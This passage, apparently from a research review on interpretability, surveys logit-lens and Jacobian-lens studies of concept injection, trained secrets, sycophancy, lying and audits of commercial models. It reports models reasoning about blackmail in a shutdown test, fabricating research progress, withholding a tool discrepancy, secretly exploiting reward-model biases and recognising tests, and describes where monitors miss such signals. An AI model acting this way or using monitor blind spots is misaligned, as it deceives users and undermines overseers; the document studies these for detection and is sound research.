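The injection stops at layer 42, but the logit lens doesn't show the probability of "yes" rising until about layer 48. The difference between injected and uninjected runs is largest at the peak described earlier, around layers 58 to 62, and shrinks sharply before the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found this pattern consistently across their prompts.

The probability of "yes" also rises in the middle of the network when no concept is injected. The vgel.me post describes two humps in the curve. The first, at about layers 46 to 52, appears only with strong injection and the long prompt. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 61, appears in every run, though it is lower without injection. In every run, the probability then drops steeply over the final two layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also plot the curve without injection but give no figures for it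 in the text.

The evidence for a trace is therefore the difference between the two runs. A high "yes" at layer 60 is not enough by itself, because the readout also leans toward "yes" when there is nothing to detect. At least part of the late fall is also common to all the runs, and a tuned lens fitted on such prompts would absorb that part.

Without the document, the final probabilities of 0.2% and 0.3% are about 0.4 logits apart. If the last layers only subtracted the same amount from the "yes" logit in both runs, the runs would also be 0.4 logits apart at layer 60, which is a gap of at most 10 percentage points. A wider gap at layer 60 would mean that something also shrinks the separation in logits. Later layers could do this by cancelling the signal, but a larger residual stream at the final normalization would have the same effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest several causes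 for the late fall, including post-training, but tested none of them.

### Identifying the concept

Many kinds of disturbance might raise "yes", so the researchers also tested whether the readout identifies the concept. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection", in shuffled order, and asked for the number of the injected one. At each layer they read the probabilities of the digits, dropped "no injection" and rescaled the rest. They then computed the mutual information between the injected concept i and the predicted concept j:

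MI = Σ P(i, j) · log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

This is zero if the prediction doesn't depend on the injected concept. If the prediction is always right, it equals log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

When the prompt described the intervention accurately, the mutual information at layer 62 was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document. The highest value for any prompt was 1.66 bits. The mutual information fell in the last layers, as P("yes") did. The table breaks down the 1.05-bit result.

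| Concept | Predicted when injected | Predicted on average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

The readout favours "programming" and "truth" whichever concept the researchers inject, but it favours each more when it is the injected concept. It almost never picks "cats", although injecting a "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" to 53% in the blog post's version of the experiment. A prompt can evidently make the model likely to report an injection even when the readout can't identify the injected concept.

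Neither random noise nor a bias towards "yes" would produce this pattern. A tendency to write the injected word would not produce it either, because the answer is a digit whose meaning changes with every shuffle. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026) object, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, that the effects of an injection can last without the model recognising them. A "programming" vector alters the cached keys and values. When the model later reads a list that includes "programming", those values may favour that entry, much as an earlier paragraph about software might.

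Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. They note that mutual information was highest under a prompt where yes-or-no detection was no better than chance, and that persistence alone could be enough to answer their vague question about a salient concept. But prompts with higher mutual information also tended to produce more "yes" answers to injections (a correlation of 0.68), which may mean that the two have a common source. The correlation doesn't account for false alarms, though, and it was weak and not statistically significant in two larger models.

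The larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, also responded differently to the prompts. Qwen's balanced accuracy rose from 55% without a document to 88.6% with the explanatory one. Its best score, 96.6%, came from combining the false claim about fine-tuning with the poetic text. Llama scored 75.2% without a document but only 37.9% with the explanatory one. With that document, it said "yes" in 97% of uninjected runs and, as the balanced accuracy implies, in about 73% of injected runs, so the injection made a "yes" less likely. Both models showed a fall over the final layers. The finding that models respond to injection in some way seems to generalize better than any particular method of eliciting the response.

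### Models that answer "no" to an injection

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. In their main experiment, they kept the vector active while the model replied, as Lindsey had. Depending on the layer, the Qwen model claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies, and the Llama model in 4.3% to 31.7%. Without an injection, the Qwen model made no such claim in 30 trials and the Llama model made none in 50, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% and 6%.

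To study cases where the model failed to notice the injection, they took trials in which it coherently answered "no" and tracked the ratio p(yes)/p(no) across layers. For Lindsey's 50 original concepts, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher in the middle layers with injection than without, but it fell again in the late layers. An appendix to the same paper gives the increase as 10⁶ to 10¹² times and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

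This is the closest parallel to the layer gap in the 32-billion-parameter model. A push towards "yes" on every question would not explain the rise, because injection left the ratio at or below its normal level in most layers on ordinary control questions whose answer is "no". But even a thousandfold rise in the ratio can leave "yes" improbable. Both words may have been unlikely openings, since the prompt didn't tell the model to begin with either.

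### A general push towards "yes"

Researchers usually check for a general push toward "yes" by asking questions with obvious answers during injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that P("yes") moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. It moved by up to 8.0 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On the question about injection, it moved by 39.1 points with the explanatory document, but with some other documents it moved less than it did on the misconceptions.

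Questions with obvious answers are a weak control, because a probability near 0% or 100% barely changes even when the logits do. In the vgel.me post, the "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" on such questions from 0.001% to 0.005%. This is a fivefold increase, or about 1.6 logits, though the post treats it as no significant shift. With the same document, the vector raised the log-odds of "yes" on the question about injection by 5.0. The control figures are heavily rounded, but they suggest that a general push toward "yes" accounts for perhaps a third of the effect.

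Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer count another of the post's results as detection. The post had reported that the model could detect a vector for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that a model can acquire from narrow fine-tuning, in this case on insecure code. Control questions with obvious answers had again shown almost no change. When the researchers added control questions without a clear answer, "yes" rose by 16.6 points on those and only 2.0 points on the questions about injection.

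Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, avoided the problem by comparing logits directly. They injected vectors into one sentence of a prompt and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it had detected a thought there. Without injection, the logit for "YES" was 3.96 lower than the logit for "NO". The strongest injection at layer 0 raised "YES" by 3.19 relative to "NO", so on average the written answer would still have been "NO". But counting any rise above the usual level as a detection gave an accuracy of 97.3%.

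The researchers then repeated the injection with factual questions, such as the one about breathing underwater, and "YES" gained 3.22 logits. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question differed by 0.01 logits on average and had a correlation of 0.999. In this model and setting, practically none of the shift can therefore be attributed to the model detecting the injection. A study without the factual questions would have reported near-perfect introspection.

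Lederman and Mahowald found that injection rarely changed models' answers to plain factual questions, but more often changed their answers to questions closer in form to the one about injected thoughts. For instance, they told the Qwen model that they might give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it could feel them. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, it said it could in 29% of coherent replies. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, a claim it always rejected without injection.

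These rates were lower than the rate for the real question at the same settings, and Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of introspection. But at many other layers, an injected model was about as likely to report its own injection as to say, after reading a transcript with no evidence either way, that another model had received one. They had once interpreted the layers where these two rates differed as a sign that the model had direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this after finding that prompts about the model's own injection produced the same low rates when they were as long as the prompts about another model, which meant that prompt length had caused much of the difference.

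### Locating the injection

Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and tested whether the model could tell which one. The model had to add the sentence number to a reply that already said it had detected a thought in "SENTENCE", so a bias towards answering "yes" wouldn't help it choose the number. When the injection was at layer 2, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In another task, it picked the more strongly altered of two sentences up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the injection came much later in the network.

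Here, by contrast, the logit lens shows the right answer building up over the layers. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, the right number scored highest of the five in 28% of trials at layer 4, close to the 20% expected by chance. This rose to 60% by layer 12 and levelled off at 72% by layer 20 of 32. Hahami and colleagues interpret the gradual rise as computation that turns the disturbance into an answer. They report no collapse before the output, so an injected signal can build up and reach the text.

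This may be partly because the reply already contains the "yes", so the model only has to complete a claim that it would otherwise reject. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also read digits in their identification test, and there the information fell in the last layers. The two studies used different models, prompts and injected layers, so comparing them can't isolate a cause.

A model can succeed at this task without recognizing that it has been tampered with. In all 32 heads of the layer just after the injection, attention from the end of the prompt increased most towards the altered sentence. A sentence that attracts extra attention may be easy to pick out whatever the cause, as a sentence in capitals would be. Hahami and colleagues attribute the ability to general-purpose mechanisms, not to a specialized circuit for introspection.

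### Something unusual or something injected

Even a response that is specific to the question may show only that the model detected something odd, not which concept was injected. The wrong guesses in Lederman and Mahowald's study suggest this. The Qwen model said "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases where it claimed a detection but named a specific wrong concept. "Apple" was also the Llama model's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the signal carried the concept, we would expect wrong guesses for "trumpets" to be related to music more often than to fruit.

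Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change detection and identification separately. Replacing the model's initial "Ok." with the injected word raised correct identifications more than detections. Stopping the injection before the reply barely changed detection rates, but it reduced mentions of the concept when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. They conclude that the models first detect an anomaly and name the concept only later, when continued steering makes the model write the word.

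Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the usual design can't show whether a model detects an injection or just an unusual state. It has only normal and injected trials, so "my state is unusual" and "someone altered my activations" are true in exactly the same trials. They added a third condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

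Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, in that they detected a fair number of injections and raised few false alarms on normal trials. When they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", both also labelled many prompt-only trials as injections. When manipulation by text was added as a third option, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and was biased towards answering "injection", while Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards answering "nothing". Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original effect but failed the three-way version. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, consistent with its weak result in the Pearson-Vogel study when the prompt had no document.

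A bare anomaly signal can't select one concept out of nine, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take their mutual-information result as evidence of more than anomaly detection. However, persistence could account for the content and an anomaly signal for the "yes". The researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size, which raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors on the same prompts. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain the increase on its own, although later layers may be less sensitive to random directions.

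Another of Lindsey's experiments is difficult to explain by anomaly detection alone. He inserted the out-of-context word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it in the next turn. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model said the word was intended. If the model were only detecting anomalies, this second interference should have made it more likely to disown the word. The match between vector and word evidently mattered, but the "bread" representation might have persisted and simply made the word fit its context.

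Finally, a prompt about an obsession also changes the activations, so a model that confuses it with an injection may have access to its state and be wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues partly agree, since they don't define self-monitoring as the ability to tell the two apart. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without representing the network's state as a state. Even a perfect score in the three-way test wouldn't distinguish it from real monitoring.

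### From a readable trace to a denied answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues write that models "know" (their quotation marks) about injections according to their logits while denying them in their replies. It is much easier to defend the claim that the injection left a readable trace. The text was the same in both runs but the final probabilities differed, so information about the injection reached the end of the network. This holds even under the largest estimate of a general push towards "yes", because the push would itself be an effect of the injection.

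"Knew and denied it" would be accurate only if the middle layers held something equivalent to the answer "yes, a researcher injected a thought" and the last layers suppressed it. The higher score under the false story about fine-tuning and the confusions between prompts and injections are evidence against the first condition. The network may instead retain a concept, a sense of oddity or both, which the question then turns into a higher probability of "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also describe their result only as concept-specific reporting of an intervention, and say that it doesn't establish a process that monitors the model's states.

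Another reason to doubt the second part is that "yes" also rises around layer 60 when nothing has been injected, and in those runs the final "no" is correct. Layers that lower "yes" in every run remove false alarms along with true detections. If the middle-layer signal poorly distinguishes runs with an injection from runs without one, answering "no" by default may be better, and calling that answer a denial would assume that the earlier reading was reliable.

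Applying the logit lens to the prompt-only condition of Singh and colleagues would help to show whether the last layers lower a response to unusual states in general. That would be the case if a prompt about an obsession raised the probability of "yes" at layer 60 as much as an injected vector does. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they have not tested the distinction between altered activations and altered input.

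## Models trained or led to withhold an answer

Instead of injecting a vector from outside the network, researchers can train a model to produce a piece of information internally when it replies but never write it. As with concept injection, they know the right answer and can count how often a lens finds it. Auditors of a commercial model don't know the right answer in advance, and it is uncertain how far success rates from trained secrets apply to such audits.

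### A secret word

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained models to play a version of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B for each of 20 common English nouns, all single tokens. In the training conversations, an assistant gives hints over three to five turns and the user never guesses correctly. The word never appears in them, so a model can learn it only from what the hints have in common.

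The logit lens often gave the secret word a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. In the model whose word was "smile", the probability peaked at around layers 30 to 37. Peaks often occurred at small words such as "a" and "the". Nouns naturally follow these words, which may be why a lens that reads out next-token predictions reveals the secret at those positions.

To get a guess from these readings, the researchers averaged each token's probability p at layer 32 over the T positions in a reply:

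score(v) = (1/T) · Σ_t p_t(v)

They then discarded every token the model had written and took the highest-scoring one that remained. The table gives the results for ten replies from each model.

| Method | Correct guesses, as a share of replies | Models with a correct guess in at least one of ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 2.4% | 17.5% |
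| Starting the reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| A second language model guessing from the hints | 54.5% | 95.0% |
| Logit lens, top token | 16.5% | 35.0% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 35.0% | 75.0% |

The lens revealed something that direct questions didn't, but another language model that saw only the hints guessed correctly about three times as often. Cywiński and colleagues discount this result because a model that hides an objective is unlikely to give hints about it. That is reasonable, but since the model in this experiment did give hints, the experiment can't show that the lens reveals something the text conceals well.

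The difference between the last two rows matters to anyone who doesn't already know the secret word. In more than half of the replies where the secret was among the top five tokens, another token ranked above it. Taking the top five tokens from each of ten replies could produce as many as 50 candidates. The researchers also chose layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, which they could see only because they knew the words.

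### Three kinds of secret

In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested the lens against better ways of questioning the model. They again trained Gemma models on a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag"). They also trained a Llama 3.3 70B model to follow an instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, without revealing it. The instruction was written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. They trained other Gemma models to give advice suited to a woman or, in other versions, to a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in their prompt.

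The auditor was a smaller language model. Its input included the kind of secret to look for and one prompt with its reply, with or without extra information. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the meaning of the coded instruction. GPT-4 scored how close each of the five came to the true meaning, so the coded-instruction column gives the average best score, not a success rate.

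| Information for the auditor | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompts** | | | |
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| With top logit-lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| **Direct demands for the secret** | | | |
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With top logit-lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| With a reply that starts "My secret is:" or similar | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
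| With a user's message written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

In the last row, the researchers had the model continue the user's side of the conversation from an opening such as "Yes, it's:". Secrecy training mostly affects what a model writes as the assistant, so the model may reveal the secret when it writes as someone else.

The lens did best with the secret word on ordinary prompts, where it doubled the auditor's success rate. The reply contained a hint, and the auditor could check the lens's candidates against it. When the auditor got the same kind of readings from a Gemma model without the training, the success rate was 19.4%, less than half the rate with no readings. Lens tokens unrelated to the secret can therefore mislead an auditor who trusts them.

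The logit lens lowered the auditor's score for the coded instruction on ordinary prompts, although Cywiński and colleagues describe the methods that read a model's activations as consistently helpful. The information was present in the activations, since the score rose to 48.8 when the researchers skipped the final normalization and the unembedding and looked for the token embeddings most similar to the activation vector. They suggest that this method can be easier to interpret because it may show concepts active at the current position instead of predictions of the next token. For the user's gender, the best internal method was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that splits a vector into a small number of active features. The auditor scored 85.4% with short descriptions of those features, compared with 68.2% with the lens.

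People most want to look inside a model when it has refused to answer them, and direct demands for the secret word resemble that situation. On these demands, the lens raised the success rate for the secret word only from 1.1% to 4.1%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using the secret, so the activations for many of these replies contain little information about it. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model suppressed an answer present in its activations, even when the model certainly knows the answer.

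Text-only methods scored above 95 for the coded instruction and the user's gender. They mostly failed on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that one English token. They worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. Based on these results, a forced opening is a better first choice than a lens for finding out what a model is withholding.

### Answers changed by pressure or instruction

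A user's mistaken opinion is sometimes enough to move a model away from the correct answer, even without special training. Researchers can compare the model's reply with the one it gives when no one has offered an opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a study of this kind of sycophancy, uses prompts that describe people at different levels of expertise, such as a novice in high-school statistics. Each description appears in two versions, one in the first person, as the user's own, and one in the third person. Comparing the two versions on the same question can separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of the opinion.

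Saying that the truth was "overridden" in a particular reply requires evidence that the network favoured the correct answer at some earlier layer. A reply that changes when the user states an opinion isn't enough, because the opinion may have influenced the network from the early layers onwards.

The internal pattern behind sycophancy varies between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates agreement with factual errors from agreement with opinions, which have no correct answer for the model to abandon. Gemma-3-12B-IT represented the two similarly, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represented them more distinctly. A direction or layer that identifies sycophancy in one model may therefore miss some of it in another.

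*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) studies deliberate falsehoods, as opposed to mistakes, in short answers, longer replies and whole conversations. It identifies the components and activation patterns behind lying and reports that intervening on them reduces it. According to the paper, applying the same steering vectors in the opposite direction could make a model produce more false statements. Control in both directions is good evidence that the vectors influence lying, but it isn't evidence that a true answer was readable at a middle layer, because a vector could change the general tendency to lie without containing any particular fact.

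Two smaller experiments used the Jacobian lens, which reads out words that a model is disposed to write now or later, to track specific content that a model held back. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes seven prompts with instructions to think of an item from some category without revealing it yet. While the model was still reading the request, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the lens's ranking. In the base version of the model, it typically wasn't. Because the model later wrote the word, the lens was showing a delayed answer, much like the planned rhyme in the soldier poem.

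In the other experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices, and then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens just after the forced choice, much more so than when they forced the preferred option. Yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in another 11%. When they forced a factual error instead, it argued for the error in only 3% of cases. "BUT" suggests an objection, though the readout doesn't show what the objection was or whether it would have lasted a few more sentences.

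### Audits of production models

Anthropic also applied the Jacobian lens to transcripts from safety tests of its commercial models. The researchers hadn't trained a secret into these models, so they had to judge from context whether a word in the lens's output meant what it seemed to mean.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues interpret the first three words as the model considering coercion. But the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 unmodified runs. A reader with no intention of blackmailing anyone would also notice that the emails provide leverage, so the words describe the story at least as well as they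 describe a plan.

The evidence about "fake" and "fictional" is stronger because the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the directions for words of this kind, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognizing the test was evidently one reason the model had behaved well, though it still declined to blackmail in the large majority of runs, reasoning from ethical principles. Since the model usually stated that it was in a test when the directions were not suppressed, this example is better evidence that the lens detects something the model uses than that the model was hiding it.

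In another case, an auditing program gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its reply and instead reported research progress it had made up. The lens had shown "fake", "injection" and "fraud" within the text of the invented results, which is consistent with the model taking the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

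A test with a faulty calculator shows that incriminating-sounding words in the lens output can mislead. The calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In a transcript of this kind, the lens showed "hiding" before the calculator had returned the wrong result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. After the wrong result, the lens showed "secret". The model did withhold the discrepancy from the user, but the number it gave was correct, and "hiding" alone would have suggested much worse behavior.

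### Words in models trained to misbehave

The word "secretly" appeared among the lens tokens of a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The model was first trained on invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and safety training afterwards reduced the misbehaviour without removing it. Gurnee and colleagues tested a version from each stage, along with a normal model for comparison, on 40 ordinary coding requests. They started each reply with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten lens tokens.

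The normal model showed almost none of these words. The other three showed many, even when asked to write a program that checks credit-card numbers, a task with no test to cheat on. The words were already common in the version trained only on the documents. Reinforcement learning increased the count and safety training lowered it again, so the count partly reflects the training history. But a model trained on descriptions of cheating may show "secretly" without having learned to cheat, so an auditor can't tell from a high count whether a model has learned to cheat or only been trained on such descriptions.

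Another model had a concealed objective of exploiting biases in the reward models used to score AI replies. It learned about these biases in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and learned to exploit them without telling the user. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 Jacobian-lens tokens on prompts of every kind, including "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in a comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions.

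Gurnee and colleagues also had a large advantage because they already knew which two words to count. Most of the list at those positions consisted of words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An auditor who didn't know the two words would have had to notice them among the rest and guess what they meant together.

### A check with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, approached the same problem with a method that writes sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training adjusts both to minimize

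L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where AR(z) is the reconstructed vector. The descriptions in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors. Nothing in this objective requires a description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on written summaries of the text from which the vectors came.

They used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated a description at each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to an evaluation. One description that did was enough to count the transcript as showing recognition. By this measure, the model recognized a test in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those it never mentioned a test. Spoken recognition exceeded 5% only in the blackmail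 evaluation.

The 5% line comes from ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Counting a transcript as aware when just one description in 50 is flagged also magnifies small error rates. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently at each token, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Results just above the line therefore mean little, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparisons.

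The comparisons mostly came out as expected if the method detects when a model recognises a test. Steering the model towards the idea that it is being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

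In the blackmail evaluation, the measure was unexpectedly lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. The replies were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. But even descriptions taken right next to an open statement about being in a test did not mention the test, so the method can miss a thought while the model is writing it down.

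What counts as recognition is also open to question. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, a description that read "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness. The model may well identify a famous benchmark from its format, but this doesn't establish that it treated the occasion as a test of its conduct or would have behaved differently elsewhere.

NLA descriptions also contain many fabricated claims. According to The Decoder's news report *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their statements about general topics in the text were right about 64% of the time, and specific quotations or numbers 24%. Statements about what the model believes can't be checked against the text in this way, so the researchers looked for themes that recur across tokens and confirmed their main cases by other means. For the faulty calculator, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the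 misreported answer. A separate trace of how features influenced the output indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods on about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. They built a simple Jacobian-lens score from the words "fictional" and "simulation", relative to a hundred unrelated words. Positions that the NLA had flagged scored higher than unflagged ones 85.3% of the time (an AUC of 0.853). That is substantial agreement between methods that work quite differently, but the NLA had flagged only 198 positions, or 0.2%. An AUC of this size roughly allows a cutoff on the lens score that catches 80% of the flagged positions and wrongly includes 25% of the rest. Such a cutoff would select about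 23,600 positions, of which the NLA had flagged fewer than one in a hundred.

### From planted secrets to natural ones

The way a model is trained to keep a secret can make the secret easier to read from its activations. In an earlier draft of their larger study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat, and the figures in the table come from those models. The first secret-word study describes its training data as game conversations, so its success rates may be inflated by the same effect.

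Even the improved models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. A model that learns a secret over long and varied training might spread it across many directions, none of which matches a single word. The experiments also tend to use secrets that the model needs in order to reply. A model must represent gold in some way to give a hint about it, but it can discuss posture or exercise without representing an objective that it would pursue only in other circumstances.

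Planted secrets can be harder to extract in one respect, because the model is explicitly trained to refuse to reveal them. For the secret word, this training suppressed the token that a forced opening would otherwise have produced. A model without such training might answer when asked. We don't know which of these effects is larger in a commercial model.

The problem of choosing among candidates is easier to measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor investigate a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the model in which Gurnee and colleagues counted "reward" and "bias". The auditor could question the model and read NLA descriptions, but it didn't know what to look for and had no access to the training data. According to The Decoder, it identified the root cause in 12% of runs, while auditors with conversation alone or with an SAE almost never did. This is an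 improvement, but the signal is far more consistent when researchers already know the two words.

Some of that 12% may also depend on how the researchers built the NLA. They made it from the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented reward-model biases, and its descriptions may draw on that knowledge as well as on the vector. The results also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network often named individual biases but never the idea of exploiting a reward model.

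The best naturally occurring example with independent confirmation involves no deception. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply in the prompt's original language, and they later found such examples. Gurnee and colleagues gave the same transcript to an auditor equipped with the Jacobian lens. The lens showed no specifically Russian words at those early positions, and the auditor concluded that the model had not yet represented the user as Russian.

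## Why late layers lower a token's probability

In several of the experiments so far, a word ranked high in the later middle layers and fell just before the output. The network may have suppressed an answer, but late layers also lower a token's probability when they select which of several relevant words comes next, correct predictable errors, adjust confidence or remove vectors that earlier layers used and that are no longer needed. To find out which of these happened, researchers identify the components that changed the word's score, then alter those components and see how the output changes.

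### Splitting a logit into contributions

The residual stream is a sum, so a final logit is one too. Let c stand for anything added to the stream at the last position (the token's own vector, or the output of an attention head or an MLP), let g be the learned weights of the final normalization, and let ρ be the size by which the normalization divides. If u_t is the unembedding row for token t, then

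z_t = Σ_c u_t · (g ⊙ c) / ρ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. (Some models' normalizations also subtract a mean or add a constant, which changes the bookkeeping slightly.) Each term is one component's contribution to the logit, and computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. Replacing u_t with u_yes − u_no gives each component's contribution to the difference between the two logits.

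Let d be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If these are the only two possible tokens, P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The table shows how d changes over the last two layers of an imaginary 62-layer model.

| Source | Added to "yes" | Added to "no" | Running difference | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to layer 60 | 9 | 3 | +6 | 99.75% |
| Layer 61, attention | −2 | 0 | +4 | 98.20% |
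| Layer 61, MLP | −1 | +2 | +1 | 73.11% |
| Layer 62, attention | 0 | +1 | 0 | 50.00% |
| Layer 62, MLP | −1 | +5 | −6 | 0.25% |

The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits falls by 12, from +6 to −6, and the probability of "yes" drops from near certainty to one reply in 400. Eight of the 12 logits come from increases in the score of "no", and the other four from decreases in the score of "yes". The attention heads in layer 61 lowered the score of "yes" by 2 logits but reduced its probability by only 1.6 percentage points, while the heads in layer 62 raised the score of "no" by 1 logit and reduced the probability of "yes" by 23 points. Someone looking for the responsible component on a plot of probability would overlook the heads in layer 61.

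The logit lens would show different values at intermediate layers because it divides by the vector's size at each layer rather than by the final size ρ.

Contributions are also larger and conflict more than the net result suggests. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, computed them for single neurons and single attention channels in 18 models, including some from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 families. The contributions against the token the model predicted totalled a median of seven times the net, so a net of 1 would mean about 8 in favour and 7 against. The abstract instead compares the opposing contributions with those in favour, which is hard to reconcile with the token being the model's top prediction. On Oskin's main model, which has the same design as the smallest GPT-2, the opposing contributions were 20 times the net.

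Negative contributions are therefore normal even for a word the model goes on to write. If a late component lowers the probability of "yes", that alone doesn't show that the effect is specific to that word.

Oskin thinks most of the opposing contributions maintain the residual stream rather than support another answer. One piece of evidence is that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives, whatever the model is about to predict. Another is an experiment that kept only eight components at a position, set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, and let the eight recompute. The main model still produced the same token, while eight random components did so on none of 115 predictions. This shows a few components are enough to rank a token first. It is weaker evidence about the token's probability, which could change a good deal without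 changing which token ranks first, or about cases where "yes" and "no" have similar probabilities.

### From relevant words to the next word

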